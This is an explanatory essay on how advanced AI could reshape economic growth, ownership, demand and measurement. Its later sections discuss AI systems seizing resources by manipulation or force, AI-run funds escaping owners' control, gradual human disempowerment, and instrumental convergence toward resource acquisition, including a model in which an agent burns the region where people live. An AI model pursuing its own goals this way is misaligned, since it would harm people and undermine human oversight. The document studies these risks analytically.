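In the extreme scenario, productivity growth would more than double within eighteen months, which economists would probably notice. The substantial scenario would be harder to recognise because it would raise productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points, less than the 0.65-point rise during the information technology boom of the late 1990s. Statisticians also often revise their first estimates. Surveys of how much work people do with AI could distinguish the scenarios sooner, since AI's share of work in early 2028 is more than three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

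In other models, a growth explosion would come with less warning. Growth stays low for decades if firms automate the same number of tasks each year, and Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations look alike for 75 years. In such cases, ordinary growth in 2026 fits lasting slow growth and a later explosion equally well.

A surge in investment would not be enough to show that the extreme scenario was under way. That scenario requires enormous spending on equipment, so GDP could rise quickly before productivity does, but the same early pattern would appear if investors had overestimated AI. Better indicators would be the prices at which AI does whole jobs, the tasks that firms still keep for people, and the share of research that AI can complete without help.

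### What the forecasts assume about AI goals

Korinek and colleagues treat AI as equipment that firms use when it lowers their costs. Its owners receive the income it earns, and the supply of capital depends on the rate of return. AI systems in the model make no choices of their own, so the scenarios don't cover cases where an AI system's goals differ from its owners' goals.

The survey by Karger and colleagues describes what AI can do in each scenario but does not specify what goals the systems pursue. Respondents could take misalignment into account, and some economists mentioned that existential risk or social collapse could slow growth. The forecasts do not show how much weight respondents gave these dangers.

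Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the problem of aligning AI with human interests, and acknowledges that this may be wrong. On that assumption, Agent World is so productive that avoiding it until 2045 would make sense only if the benefits in safety, stability or fairness were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP. This comparison counts everything the agents produce as a gain for people. Even in simulations with billions of agents, the economy saves 20% to 30% of its output, a range based on today's economies. If agents controlled this output and had their own goals, they might save far more or far less, and people might receive little of it.

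## How owners' patience and wants set the rate of growth

When machines did all the work in the earlier example, their number grew 20% a year because their owners saved 25% of output. If the owners had saved half, it would have grown 45% a year. Economists explain the saving rate by what the owners want, which is the main way goals enter a growth model.

### The saving rule

An owner can consume a unit of output now, or invest it and consume more later. The choice depends partly on the discount rate, which is how much less the owner values consumption for each year it is delayed. It also depends on aversion to uneven consumption, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as the owner consumes more. An owner who consumes twice as much values one more unit half as much if aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), and a quarter as much if it is 2.

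The owner keeps moving consumption into the future until one unit now is worth the same as the proceeds of investing it. Trammell and Korinek write this condition as

c₀^(−η) = e^(−δt) × R × c_t^(−η)

where c₀ is consumption now, c_t is consumption t years later, δ (delta) is the discount rate and η (eta) is aversion. R is what one invested unit has grown to after t years. The left side is the value of one more unit now, and the right side is the discounted value of R more units later. Solving for growth gives the saving rule, or Euler equation:

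consumption growth = (return − discount rate) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption

The return is what an investment earns in a year after depreciation. With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 1% and an aversion of 2, consumption grows by 2% a year, which is close to the rate at which it has grown in rich economies.

The table applies the rule to a machine economy. Each machine builds a quarter of a new machine a year and 5% of machines wear out each year, so the return is 20% a year. Output grows at the same rate as consumption.

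| Discount rate | Aversion | Growth | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 19% | 96% |
| 1% | 2 | 9.5% | 58% |
| 4% | 2 | 8% | 52% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.8% | 39% |
| 20% | 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 2 | −5% | 0% |

The machines are identical in every row. In the last row, the owners are so impatient that they consume everything and let the machines wear out. Within the range of discount rates economists usually consider, patience has a modest effect on growth, and aversion has a larger one because it divides the whole return.

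### Why ordinary preferences cannot stop an acceleration

Better machines might make owners save less, since they would need to invest less to reach a given standard of living. Trammell and Korinek accept that the saving rate could move either way as returns rise. For the owners in the second row, the rate falls from 58% to 54% if each machine builds half a machine a year instead of a quarter, but growth rises from 9.5% to 22%. As the return rises further, their saving rate falls toward one divided by their aversion, which is 50%, but never below it. With an aversion of 10, the rate would approach 10%.

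Therefore, if technology keeps improving the machines and owners' aversion stays below some ceiling, the saving rate cannot fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating. The exception is an owner whose aversion keeps rising fast enough as consumption grows.

Suppose the machines improve by 2% a year, so that returns eventually double every 35 years. If aversion doubles whenever consumption doubles, growth settles at 2% a year. If aversion rises only by a fixed amount each time consumption doubles, growth still accelerates.

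The kind of aversion that stops the acceleration is an extreme form of satiation, in which more resources do little or nothing to satisfy someone's wants. If an owner's aversion stays at 2, consuming ten times as much makes another unit worth a hundred times less to them. If it starts at 2 and rises in proportion to consumption, another unit becomes worth about 65 million times less.

### Do human wants satiate?

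Economic history provides a rough test of whether people become satiated as they get richer. American output per person has grown about 29-fold since 1820 at a fairly steady rate. If aversion had risen in proportion to consumption, keeping growth steady would have required the return on capital, minus the discount rate, to rise 29-fold too, for example from 4% to 116%. Returns have risen far less than that, so people have not become satiated in this way so far. But at 20% growth, the next 29-fold increase would take only about 18 years, and nobody has observed how whole populations behave beyond that level.

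Wants for particular goods do satiate. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas (2026) borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen 40,000-fold, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. One reader replied that use per person had risen about 13,000-fold. Even then, spending on light would have fallen by two thirds.

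People spent the money they saved on other things. Imas lists air conditioning, foreign travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, and suggests that AI could add personalised companions and longer lives. This kind of novelty may have limits, because enjoying most goods takes time and even rich people have only 24 hours in a day. But some wants have no obvious limit, such as the wish to own more than one's neighbours, which can't be satisfied for everyone at once.

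Owners may also keep accumulating wealth after they have all the consumption they want. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) assumes that rich households value wealth for its own sake and save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. It cites earlier research which found that such preferences describe the saving of the richest 1% of Americans well. Satiation would therefore stop an acceleration only if owners also lost interest in wealth, status, influence and what they could give to their children or to charity.

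It seems unlikely that every owner would become satiated. If most did, the others would keep investing, and their share of total wealth would rise.

### How patient owners come to hold most of the wealth

Patience has the same effect. Owners with logarithmic utility spend a share of their wealth equal to their discount rate each year and reinvest the rest. If two such owners earn the same return, but one discounts the future at 1% a year and the other at 4%, the patient owner's wealth grows 3 percentage points faster, whatever the return. The table assumes a return of 5% and starts with the patient owner holding 1% of all wealth.

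| Years | Patient owner's share of wealth | Growth of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5% |
| 153 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 80% | 3.4% |
| 300 | 99% | 4.0% |

Growth quadruples even though neither the technology nor anyone's preferences have changed. The calculation assumes that the return stays at 5% as wealth accumulates, which is reasonable if machines do all the work. Where labour is scarce, the extra saving would push the return down.

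Economists call the idea that markets shift wealth towards certain kinds of investor the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a version of it for complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. In the long run, patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs alone determine who survives, meaning whose consumption does not dwindle to nothing. In a companion paper, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two traits into one number:

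survival index ≈ − discount rate − error in beliefs

The error is the average gap between the logarithms of the true probabilities and the believed ones. Any owner whose index is below the highest eventually has almost nothing. Suppose a fair coin decides each year which of two investments pays. If the patient owner believes that heads comes up 62% of the time, the error is about 3% a year, which cancels their whole advantage over an impatient owner who knows the odds.

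Accurate beliefs can shift wealth between investors much faster than patience can, because their effect depends on the number of bets rather than the number of years. For example, imagined investors might bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One investor knows the coin is fair and starts with 1% of all wealth, while everyone else thinks heads has a 60% chance. That investor would typically hold half of all wealth after about 225 tosses, which takes less than a year at one toss per trading day. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) likewise finds that the investor with the most accurate beliefs ends up with nearly all the wealth. In real markets, rivals would probably notice their losses and correct their beliefs long before then.

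These results depend on conditions that an AI-driven economy might not meet. Blume and Easley show that the results can fail if markets are incomplete, as all real markets are. The proof in *The Market Organism* also requires total resources to stay within fixed bounds, and Blume and Easley warn that its conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly.

Under the saving rule, faster growth favours owners whose wants fade slowly over those who are merely patient. Suppose two owners both discount at 1%, but one has an aversion of 1 and the other, whose wants fade faster, has an aversion of 2. At a return of 5%, their wealth grows by 4% and 2% a year, and the less averse owner needs 230 years to go from 1% of wealth to half. At a return of 20%, their wealth grows by 19% and 9.5% a year, and the same shift takes 48 years. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011)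 reaches a related result for investors who judge their consumption against a changing standard. In a growing economy, the investor with the lowest effective risk aversion survives, and in some cases that is the one most strongly attached to the standard.

### If AI systems were the patient owners

This literature is about human investors, but AI systems could have the traits it describes. They don't have to retire or die, and they may predict prices better than people do. A fund that reinvests everything behaves as if its discount rate were zero. Its share of all wealth would grow from 1% to half in 115 years if the other owners spent 4% of their wealth a year.

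Using AI to manage money does not produce this patience by itself. A pension fund run by AI still has to pay its members when they retire. An AI-run fund would be more patient than people only if someone had instructed it never to pay out, or if it were pursuing its own goals with money that its legal owners no longer controlled.

Even then, patience alone would concentrate wealth slowly enough for governments to respond. In the two-owner example, a yearly wealth tax of 3% on the patient owner would remove that owner's advantage. If wealth concentrated rapidly in AI-run funds, the cause would more likely be better predictions, or goals that continue to reward growth when returns are high.

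If AI systems became the main owners, their goals would affect investment before they affected consumption. When the patient owner in the example holds half of all wealth, it accounts for only a fifth of consumer spending but directs half of the capital. Growth would probably be faster than under human owners, unless the AI systems had goals that modest resources could satisfy. People would gain from that growth only to the extent that they still owned capital or had something to sell to the new owners.

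### Sated owners and displaced workers

Some economists have asked whether automation could reduce output by shifting income towards people who want little more. Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, so total demand is 200 units a day even though the machines could produce 10,000.

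The model behind the story assumes that firms produce only what people will buy:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Workers spend 90% of each extra unit of income and owners spend 20%. At first workers receive 60% of income, so on average people spend 62% of any extra income. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. After automation, workers receive 5% of income, and the average share of extra income spent falls to 23.5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have almost all they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output is then 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

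The drop in output depends heavily on how much more people buy as prices fall. With baseline spending of 40, output falls as soon as labour's share drops below 57%. With baseline spending of 60, output would not fall until labour's share dropped below 33%, and with slightly more than 80, it could not fall at all.

The crucial assumption is that nobody invests the income owners don't spend. Under the saving rule, an owner who consumes less invests more, and firms have to build the machines that the owner buys. Imas adds a version with investment, but output still falls from 100 to 37 because interest rates cannot drop far enough. Keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of it, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable opportunities. The extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* assumes about that much investment.

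The parable is also weak because an owner who wants nothing more loses nothing by letting others use the idle machines. The displaced workers could go back to fishing with their old nets and trade with one another, unless the owners kept them away from the sea and the trees. Imas himself thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, because automation would be gradual, people would find new things to want, and governments would step in. He expects weak demand to slow growth instead, and recommends a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend from shares they cannot sell.

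Fornaro and Wolf give the fullest reply to the fear of a demand collapse. In their model, automation also moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it, which causes a slump if the central bank does nothing. If the bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, automation causes a boom instead. Investment rises first, and workers eventually consume more too, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

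This policy has limits. Keeping everyone employed requires wages to fall relative to prices at first. Because employers rarely cut pay, prices have to rise. Later, weak consumer demand could require interest rates below zero, which central banks have difficulty imposing because people can hold cash instead. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidies for employment or lower taxes on labour, which would help with both problems.

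Automation could also reduce output if people save too little. Imas summarises *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages and spend the savings in old age. As software becomes more durable, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. This happens only if wage earners do nearly all the saving. Owners who planned far ahead would invest more as capital became scarcer and returns rose. In the same simulation with a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

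### A firm with market power

*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is the only seller and the only employer. The firm has 50 units of capital, which it can combine with workers or use to run machines that need no workers. Nobody will work for less than 2 units of output.

At first the firm employs about 20 units of labour, produces about 96 units of output and pays 44 of them in wages. Once the automated machines are good enough, it moves all its capital to them and dismisses all its workers. Output falls by about 40%, to just under 60 units, but the firm no longer pays wages, so its profit rises. The automated machines would have to become about two thirds more productive for output to return to its old level. Barkan warns that a financial crisis could interrupt this progress and leave the economy stuck with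 less output.

The drop in output depends more on the model's fixed amount of capital than on its lack of competition, which Barkan considers the key feature. Solving the same equations for a firm that must pay workers the full value of what they add gives a drop of similar size. With capital fixed, the firm must take every unit it gives the automated machines from the workers, who soon add less than the lowest wage they will accept. If the firm could invest its higher profits, output would recover once the capital stock had grown by about 70%, which takes three years at 20% annual growth. Barkan acknowledges that assuming fixed capital is valid only if technology improves much faster than capital accumulates, and that for some parameter values output does not drop at all.

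### Firms that automate away their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition worsens the loss of sales when firms replace workers with AI. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the cost savings, but most of the sales lost when that worker spends less are other firms' sales.

In an example with seven firms and a wage of 1, AI does a worker's task for 0.30, so replacing the worker saves 0.70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the remaining 0.70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. Because each further task is harder to automate, every firm stops at 65% of its tasks. Total profit would be highest if they all stopped at 35%, but each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do. If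 one firm made up the whole industry, it would bear the whole loss of sales and stop at 35%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that both workers and owners lose, and that better AI widens the gap. They find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because neither affects the gain from automating one more task. A tax of 0.30 on each automated task would make firms stop automating at 35%.

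Physical output never falls in the basic version of this model, because AI and workers produce the same amount at each task. Spending, prices and profits fall instead, so customers get the same goods for less money. The model is therefore an argument that firms may automate too much, not evidence that automation shrinks the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that AI would have to displace workers faster than anyone has yet observed to cause the combination of mass layoffs and falling profits that the model predicts.

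The harm to profits arises because the model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the problem disappears if owners spend a large enough share of their earnings (half, in the example). If lost sales exceed the cost saving, no share is large enough. The extension counts only owners' consumption. Orders for new machines would also create sales, so owners who want to keep expanding could sustain demand even if they consumed very little.

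## An economy whose buyers are machines

A common objection to forecasts of AI-driven growth is that production must stop once people earn nothing, because nobody could buy the products. Imas traces the idea to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. Ford reasoned that the workers in a mass market are also its customers, so an economy that automates most of its jobs "must ultimately go into decline".

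Ford is right that some firms would suffer, such as a chain that sells cheap clothes to workers who lose their wages. But the money from every sale becomes someone's income. If wages on the island fell from 67 units to zero, the owners of the equipment would receive all 100 units of income, enough to buy all 100 units of output. Demand falls short only if the people who receive the income neither spend nor invest it, as owners might if they already had all they wanted.

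Firms are also buyers. Power companies buy chips, chipmakers buy electricity, and both pay for repairs. If firms kept expanding, their orders would grow every year.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy that buys everything it makes. Each production process has fixed inputs and outputs, and whatever firms produce in one period becomes an input in the next. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes this as a closed economy that needs no outside sources of supply. Von Neumann looked for the fastest rate at which all goods could grow together, which is the largest number ρ (rho) for which every good satisfies

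output ≥ ρ × input

The economy can expand if ρ is above 1, and it has to shrink if ρ is below 1.

Suppose an economy makes only chips and energy. A unit of chips uses up 0.2 units of chips and 0.4 of energy, and a unit of energy uses up 0.4 units of chips and 0.2 of energy. Firms that start with 60 units of each can make 100 units of each:

chips used = 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 60

energy used = 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 60

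Here ρ is 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, so output grows by 67% each period if firms reinvest all of it. In the next period they use 100 units of each good and make 167.

The chipmakers and energy companies together buy everything they produce, and no person buys anything. If both goods cost $1 a unit, the chipmakers earn $100 and spend $33 on chips and $67 on energy for the next round. The energy companies also earn $100, and they spend $67 on chips and $33 on energy. Together they buy exactly 100 units of each good.

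People can take part of the output, but growth is then slower:

growth = share reinvested ÷ 0.6 − 1

| Share of output people consume | Growth per period |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 0% |
| 50% | −17% |

When people receive 40% of output, or 80 of the 200 units, the economy makes the same amount in every period. If they took more, firms would not have enough left to replace the inputs they used up.

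The growth rate also depends on the production methods. If a unit of chips needed only 0.2 units of energy, full reinvestment would give growth of 107%. Needing more kinds of goods lowers growth. If each unit of chips or energy also required 0.1 units of repairs, and each unit of repairs used 0.2 units of chips and 0.2 of energy, growth would fall to 51%.

Von Neumann counted the food and housing that workers need as inputs, much like fuel, so replacing a worker with a machine changes only the list of inputs in his model. Binder used the same method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to estimate how fast an automated American economy could grow. In the paper's fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, while services and consumer goods shrink.

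Von Neumann's model answers the objection about missing buyers, but it doesn't explain why anyone would run an economy this way. Whoever controls the output has to choose to reinvest it every period.

### Korinek's economy of people and machines

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats the two alike. Both do work and absorb resources, such as food for a person or electricity and spare parts for a machine. How many of each there are next period depends on how much each one absorbs:

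number next period = growth factor × number this period

The growth factor rises with the resources each person or machine receives. At the subsistence level, the factor equals 1, so the population stays constant. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to fit this description.

People and machines both need something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In the simplest version of the model, machines can do all the work that people do:

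output = land^α × (work by people + work by machines)^(1 − α)

Suppose α is one half and there are 100 units of land. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to subsist. A machine does 2 units of work and needs half a unit of output. The table shows where the economy settles.

| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People own the land | 133 | 133 | 200 |
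| Machines own the land | 0 | 800 | 400 |

When people own the land, machines allow more people to live. But each person's work earns only 0.25 units, a quarter of what they need, and the rest comes from rent. If machines own the land instead, the rent pays for more machines until there are 800. This economy produces the most, but it has no people, because a person's work would earn only an eighth of what they need.

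Korinek calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand. Later that year, Korinek (2018) concluded in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". Both sources are conference slides that state results without proving them.

In the model, the human population rises and falls with income, as Thomas Malthus believed. Birth rates in rich countries no longer follow this pattern, so the 133 people in the second row are not a forecast. The result in the third row requires only the weaker assumption that people die if they can't afford to live.

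The danger to people comes from competition for whatever is in fixed supply. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses a production function without land, in which firms can build more of everything except people, and there machines and people do not compete for space. In the 2018 model, continued improvement in machines drives both wages and the human population toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

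- People keep ownership of everything except the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human consumption.
- Machines depend on some good that only people can make.

The second condition looks hard to meet, because data centres and solar farms can compete with farms and houses for land and energy. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) warns that growth could be astronomical while this competition pushes up the price of food. It compares this to the role of biofuels in recent famines. A person who spends 40% of their income on food can no longer afford the same diet if its price rises to more than two and a half times its original level, however cheap computing becomes.

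Korinek considers guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving some property rights for them, or redirecting technology. Reserving land for people would protect them even if their work were worthless, as long as someone enforced the rule.

### Who would own the machines

An economy can stop needing workers long before it stops having human owners. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the point at which automation no longer depends on workers' savings. They divide income between workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of "artificial labour", meaning AI systems and robots that do human work but that investors can build and own. They call it "automation breakaway" when

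saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income ≥ investment needed to continue automating

Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 60 and save 10% of their income, while the two kinds of owner together earn 40 and save 40% of theirs. The owners therefore save 16 and the workers save 6. If further automation costs 20 a year, 4 of that must come from workers' savings. If workers' income then falls to 45, the owners earn 55 and save 22, which covers the full cost.

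The shift in income from workers to owners can matter more than total output. If output fell to 95 but workers received only 38 of it, the owners would save 22.8, so automation would be easier to finance even though the economy had shrunk. Edhan and Hellman also warn that automation may run out of finance if it destroys wages before the owners' savings are large enough. This is a narrower and more defensible version of the fear that displacing workers will halt the economy.

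Their paper is a draft from October 2026, and its results depend on each group saving a fixed share of its income. Breakaway also doesn't show whether machines have escaped human control. People could own all the artificial labour, and if they decided to consume its income, the investment would stop.

Korinek's machine-only economy therefore also requires machines to gain control of resources. He suggests that they could do this legally, by accumulating wealth through higher productivity or greater patience, or illegally, by manipulation or force. Computer viruses already use computing power without permission.

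The law gives AI systems less scope to own property than the model implies, because it generally treats them as property, so their earnings belong to their owners. But companies can own land and chips, and Korinek describes large technology companies as forerunners of his machine agents because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while shareholders have little control. Those shareholders can still sell their shares, and a majority can usually replace the board. A foundation has no shareholders, so if its charter required it to reinvest everything and AI systems made its decisions, it could act much like one of Korinek's machine owners without changing who may legally own property.

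Such a foundation would still depend on courts to enforce its contracts, and governments could tax or dissolve it. The machine-only economy could therefore exist only if governments chose not to intervene or no longer could. Hadfield and Koh (2025) list the institutions required for markets with AI agents among the open questions in their survey for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

### What GDP would measure

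GDP counts only final goods, so if firms sell mainly to one another, an economy's measured growth depends heavily on which purchases statisticians treat as final rather than as inputs.

In the economy of chips and energy, firms use up 120 units and make 200, so GDP is 80. If people consume those 80 units, GDP is 80 again in the next period. If firms reinvest everything, GDP in the first period is still 80, because statisticians count the increase in inputs from 120 to 200 as investment, and in the next period it rises to 133. An economy with no consumers can therefore show 67% growth under the ordinary GDP rules. A measure that counted only what people buy would be zero in every period.

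Measured growth could also change when statisticians reclassify a purchase. Equipment usually counts as investment only if firms use it for more than a year. Suppose the chips in the example just pass that test. GDP does not subtract equipment that wears out, so in the first period it is 200 minus the 60 units of energy used up, or 140. Then suppose firms begin replacing their chips slightly sooner, and statisticians reclassify the chips as inputs, which GDP does subtract. GDP in the next period is 133, an apparent fall of 5%, although physical production rose by 67%. If statisticians noticed the break, they could remove it by revising the earlier figure.

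Some of this ambiguity already exists. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides American spending in 2018 into 68% absorbed by people as consumption, 18% absorbed by machines as investment, and 17% shared between them through government. (The total exceeds 100% because imports exceeded exports.) He thinks this greatly understates the machines' share, because firms record most of what machines absorb as running costs. But counting all investment as absorbed by machines also overstates their share, because investment includes new houses.

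Gross output can also hide how much production goes into replacing worn-out machines. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), output falls by 12% as the measure of automation rises from 0 to 0.25. As a share of output, replacement investment doubles from 11% to 22% and consumption drops from 89% to 74%. Output net of replacement falls by 23%, which is closer to what people lose.

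#### Whose spending sets the weights

Even if everyone agreed on which goods were final, statisticians would have to decide how much weight to give each one. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that they average the growth of different goods according to the share of spending on each:

growth of real consumption = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

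People and machines would buy very different things. Suppose the quantity of chips grows by 60% a year and that of personal care by 1%. For a machine that spends 90% of its budget on chips and the rest on personal care, growth is 54%. For a person who spends 5% on chips and the rest on personal care, it is 4%. National accounts would weight the two rates by how much money each buyer had, so measured growth would rise as wealth moved from people to machines, even if nothing else changed. Erdil and Besiroglu make a related point about a preference for human services. If AI systems can own property, human tastes may no longer set all the prices, and physical production could grow explosively even if measured output did not.

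Measured growth can also mislead when all the buyers are people. Trammell imagines an economy that makes only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As people get used to plentiful food, they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth therefore falls toward 1%, even though people are better off than if nobody had invented quartets.

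Trammell is therefore very uncertain about how full automation would affect GDP. He tentatively estimates a chance of about one half that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, partly because new goods might keep pulling the average down. But he also notes that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that physical limits on self-copying machines are very loose. He recommends tracking energy use to measure how quickly an economy is using up natural resources, and a separate index to measure how well off people are.

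### Growth that benefits nobody

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation with extraordinary technology and wealth but no conscious beings, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Machines would trade, invent and build structures more complex than anything on Earth today. None of this would have any value if value depends on somebody being able to enjoy or suffer.

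The machine-only economy in Korinek's model could be such a place. Its output is twice as high as when people own the land, but the extra output only maintains more machines.

One reply is that the machines might have welfare. If an AI system can be harmed or benefited, the 800 machines might all be beneficiaries, and the absence of humans would not by itself make their economy worthless. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, starts from human and planetary wellbeing but accepts that credible evidence of sentience in AI would change whose flourishing counts.

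There is no agreed test for such sentience. Even if the machines were sentient, their lives might not be good, since a being that can benefit can usually suffer as well. Growth gives little reason to expect good lives, because in Korinek's steady state each machine receives only its upkeep, so higher output means more machines rather than better-off ones. Good lives for machines would also not make up for the loss to people who could no longer afford to live, unless one thinks that gains to some can justify such losses to others.

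Output could also stop tracking welfare while people are still the customers. Ruan points out that AI systems can create the wants they then satisfy, which makes a purchase weaker evidence that the buyer is better off. Ruan proposes valuing things by how much they add to people's lasting ability to live well, with GDP as only a partial signal. The theory has no equations, so no one can yet use it to work out how much growth a society should give up for more security or independence.

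### Losing influence as the economy needs people less

People can influence an economy partly because it depends on them. Workers can strike or take another job, and customers can refuse to buy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that if machines could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would lose this leverage. The machines' resource use and pollution would then be dangerous by default, because humans can survive only in a fairly narrow range of physical conditions. Such an economy could emerge from many separate decisions to replace workers, without any single company or government deciding to build it.

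*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how handing decisions to AI systems might become self-reinforcing. As AI systems speed up business, people can no longer follow events well enough to make good decisions. Handing over more decisions then seems sensible, and doing so speeds up business further.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond the economy. The paper argues that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and administrators, and that cultures serve human needs partly because people create and spread them. If AI can take over these roles, governments and cultures will be under less pressure to serve people. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for favourable laws, and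 a government that collects most of its taxes from those companies has less reason to resist. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power, and each step may look reasonable to the people who take it. The paper warns that the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly human extinction.

Many people have influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners produce little for the market, but they vote and own property, and governments pay close attention to them. If people kept their votes and a large share of the capital, they could tax machines or order them to stop, whatever their labour was worth. The comparison is imperfect, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the police and soldiers who enforce the law are people too. If machines also did the work of police and soldiers, a government could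 ignore a vote at much lower risk.

States that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Many of them are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. The evidence is inconclusive, because oil states still need people to run them.

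Another objection is that AI could help people keep control. If AI systems reliably pursue their users' goals, citizens could ask them to detect when people are losing influence and suggest ways to stop it. That would help when people don't notice the loss, but less when their interests conflict. An AI system that faithfully serves a company's owners may still advise them to dismiss workers or lobby against a tax. Each user could get what they asked for while people as a whole lost bargaining power, so citizens would also need a way to agree on common limits.

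The danger depends a great deal on the order of events. Labour still earns more than half of American income, so people now have economic leverage as well as votes to secure a share of the capital, or rights to land and a basic income. Once wages make up only a few per cent of income, people would have to rely on votes and property rights alone.

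## Whether almost any AI goal would favour growth

A machine economy grows only as long as whoever controls its output keeps reinvesting it. Some AI researchers argue that almost any AI system in control would reinvest, because more resources help with almost any goal. If they are right, people could predict how an AI-controlled economy would grow without knowing the AI's goals.

### From a final goal to economic growth

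Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described "drives" that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of the drives Omohundro lists is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have wise or modest aims. Applied to resources, the argument is roughly:

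1. An AI system has a final goal and chooses actions according to how well they serve it.
2. For most final goals, in most situations, more resources make success more likely.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this.
4. It will therefore try to acquire resources, unless the cost is too high or something counteracts the tendency.

Bostrom defends the claim about resources mainly by arguing that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build computers and defences. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that discounts the future heavily, lacks the technology to expand without using many resources, or finds that rivals already hold everything within reach.

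Growth requires three further steps:

5. The system wants enough additional resources to make it worth delaying its final goal.
6. The best way to get them is to build new productive capacity.
7. It does so through production that counts as output.

An AI's goal may not require more resources, and an AI that gains resources may not make the economy grow. A system that needs only one computer has no reason to build a chip factory. A system that takes over a company's data centre has more resources, but the economy has no more data centres than before.

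### A model of resource use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions where an agent's actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources the agent puts into a region and at some point yields more. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

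Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about a region that offers a cheap lunch, such as the one where people live:

- If the agent doesn't care about the region and has the necessary resources to spare, taking the cheap lunch never lowers its score.
- If the extra resources would also raise its score elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- The same is true if the agent does care about the region, but by less than it would gain elsewhere.

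They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, in which an agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. Burning a bit ruins it permanently but yields a unit of energy, which the agent can spend to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are three regions of 10 bits each. People live in one region, which the agent doesn't care about. The other two contain 8 ones and 12 zeros. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can reach 14 ones by burning 6 of the 12 zeros to change the other 6. If it burns the people's region too, it can reach 19.

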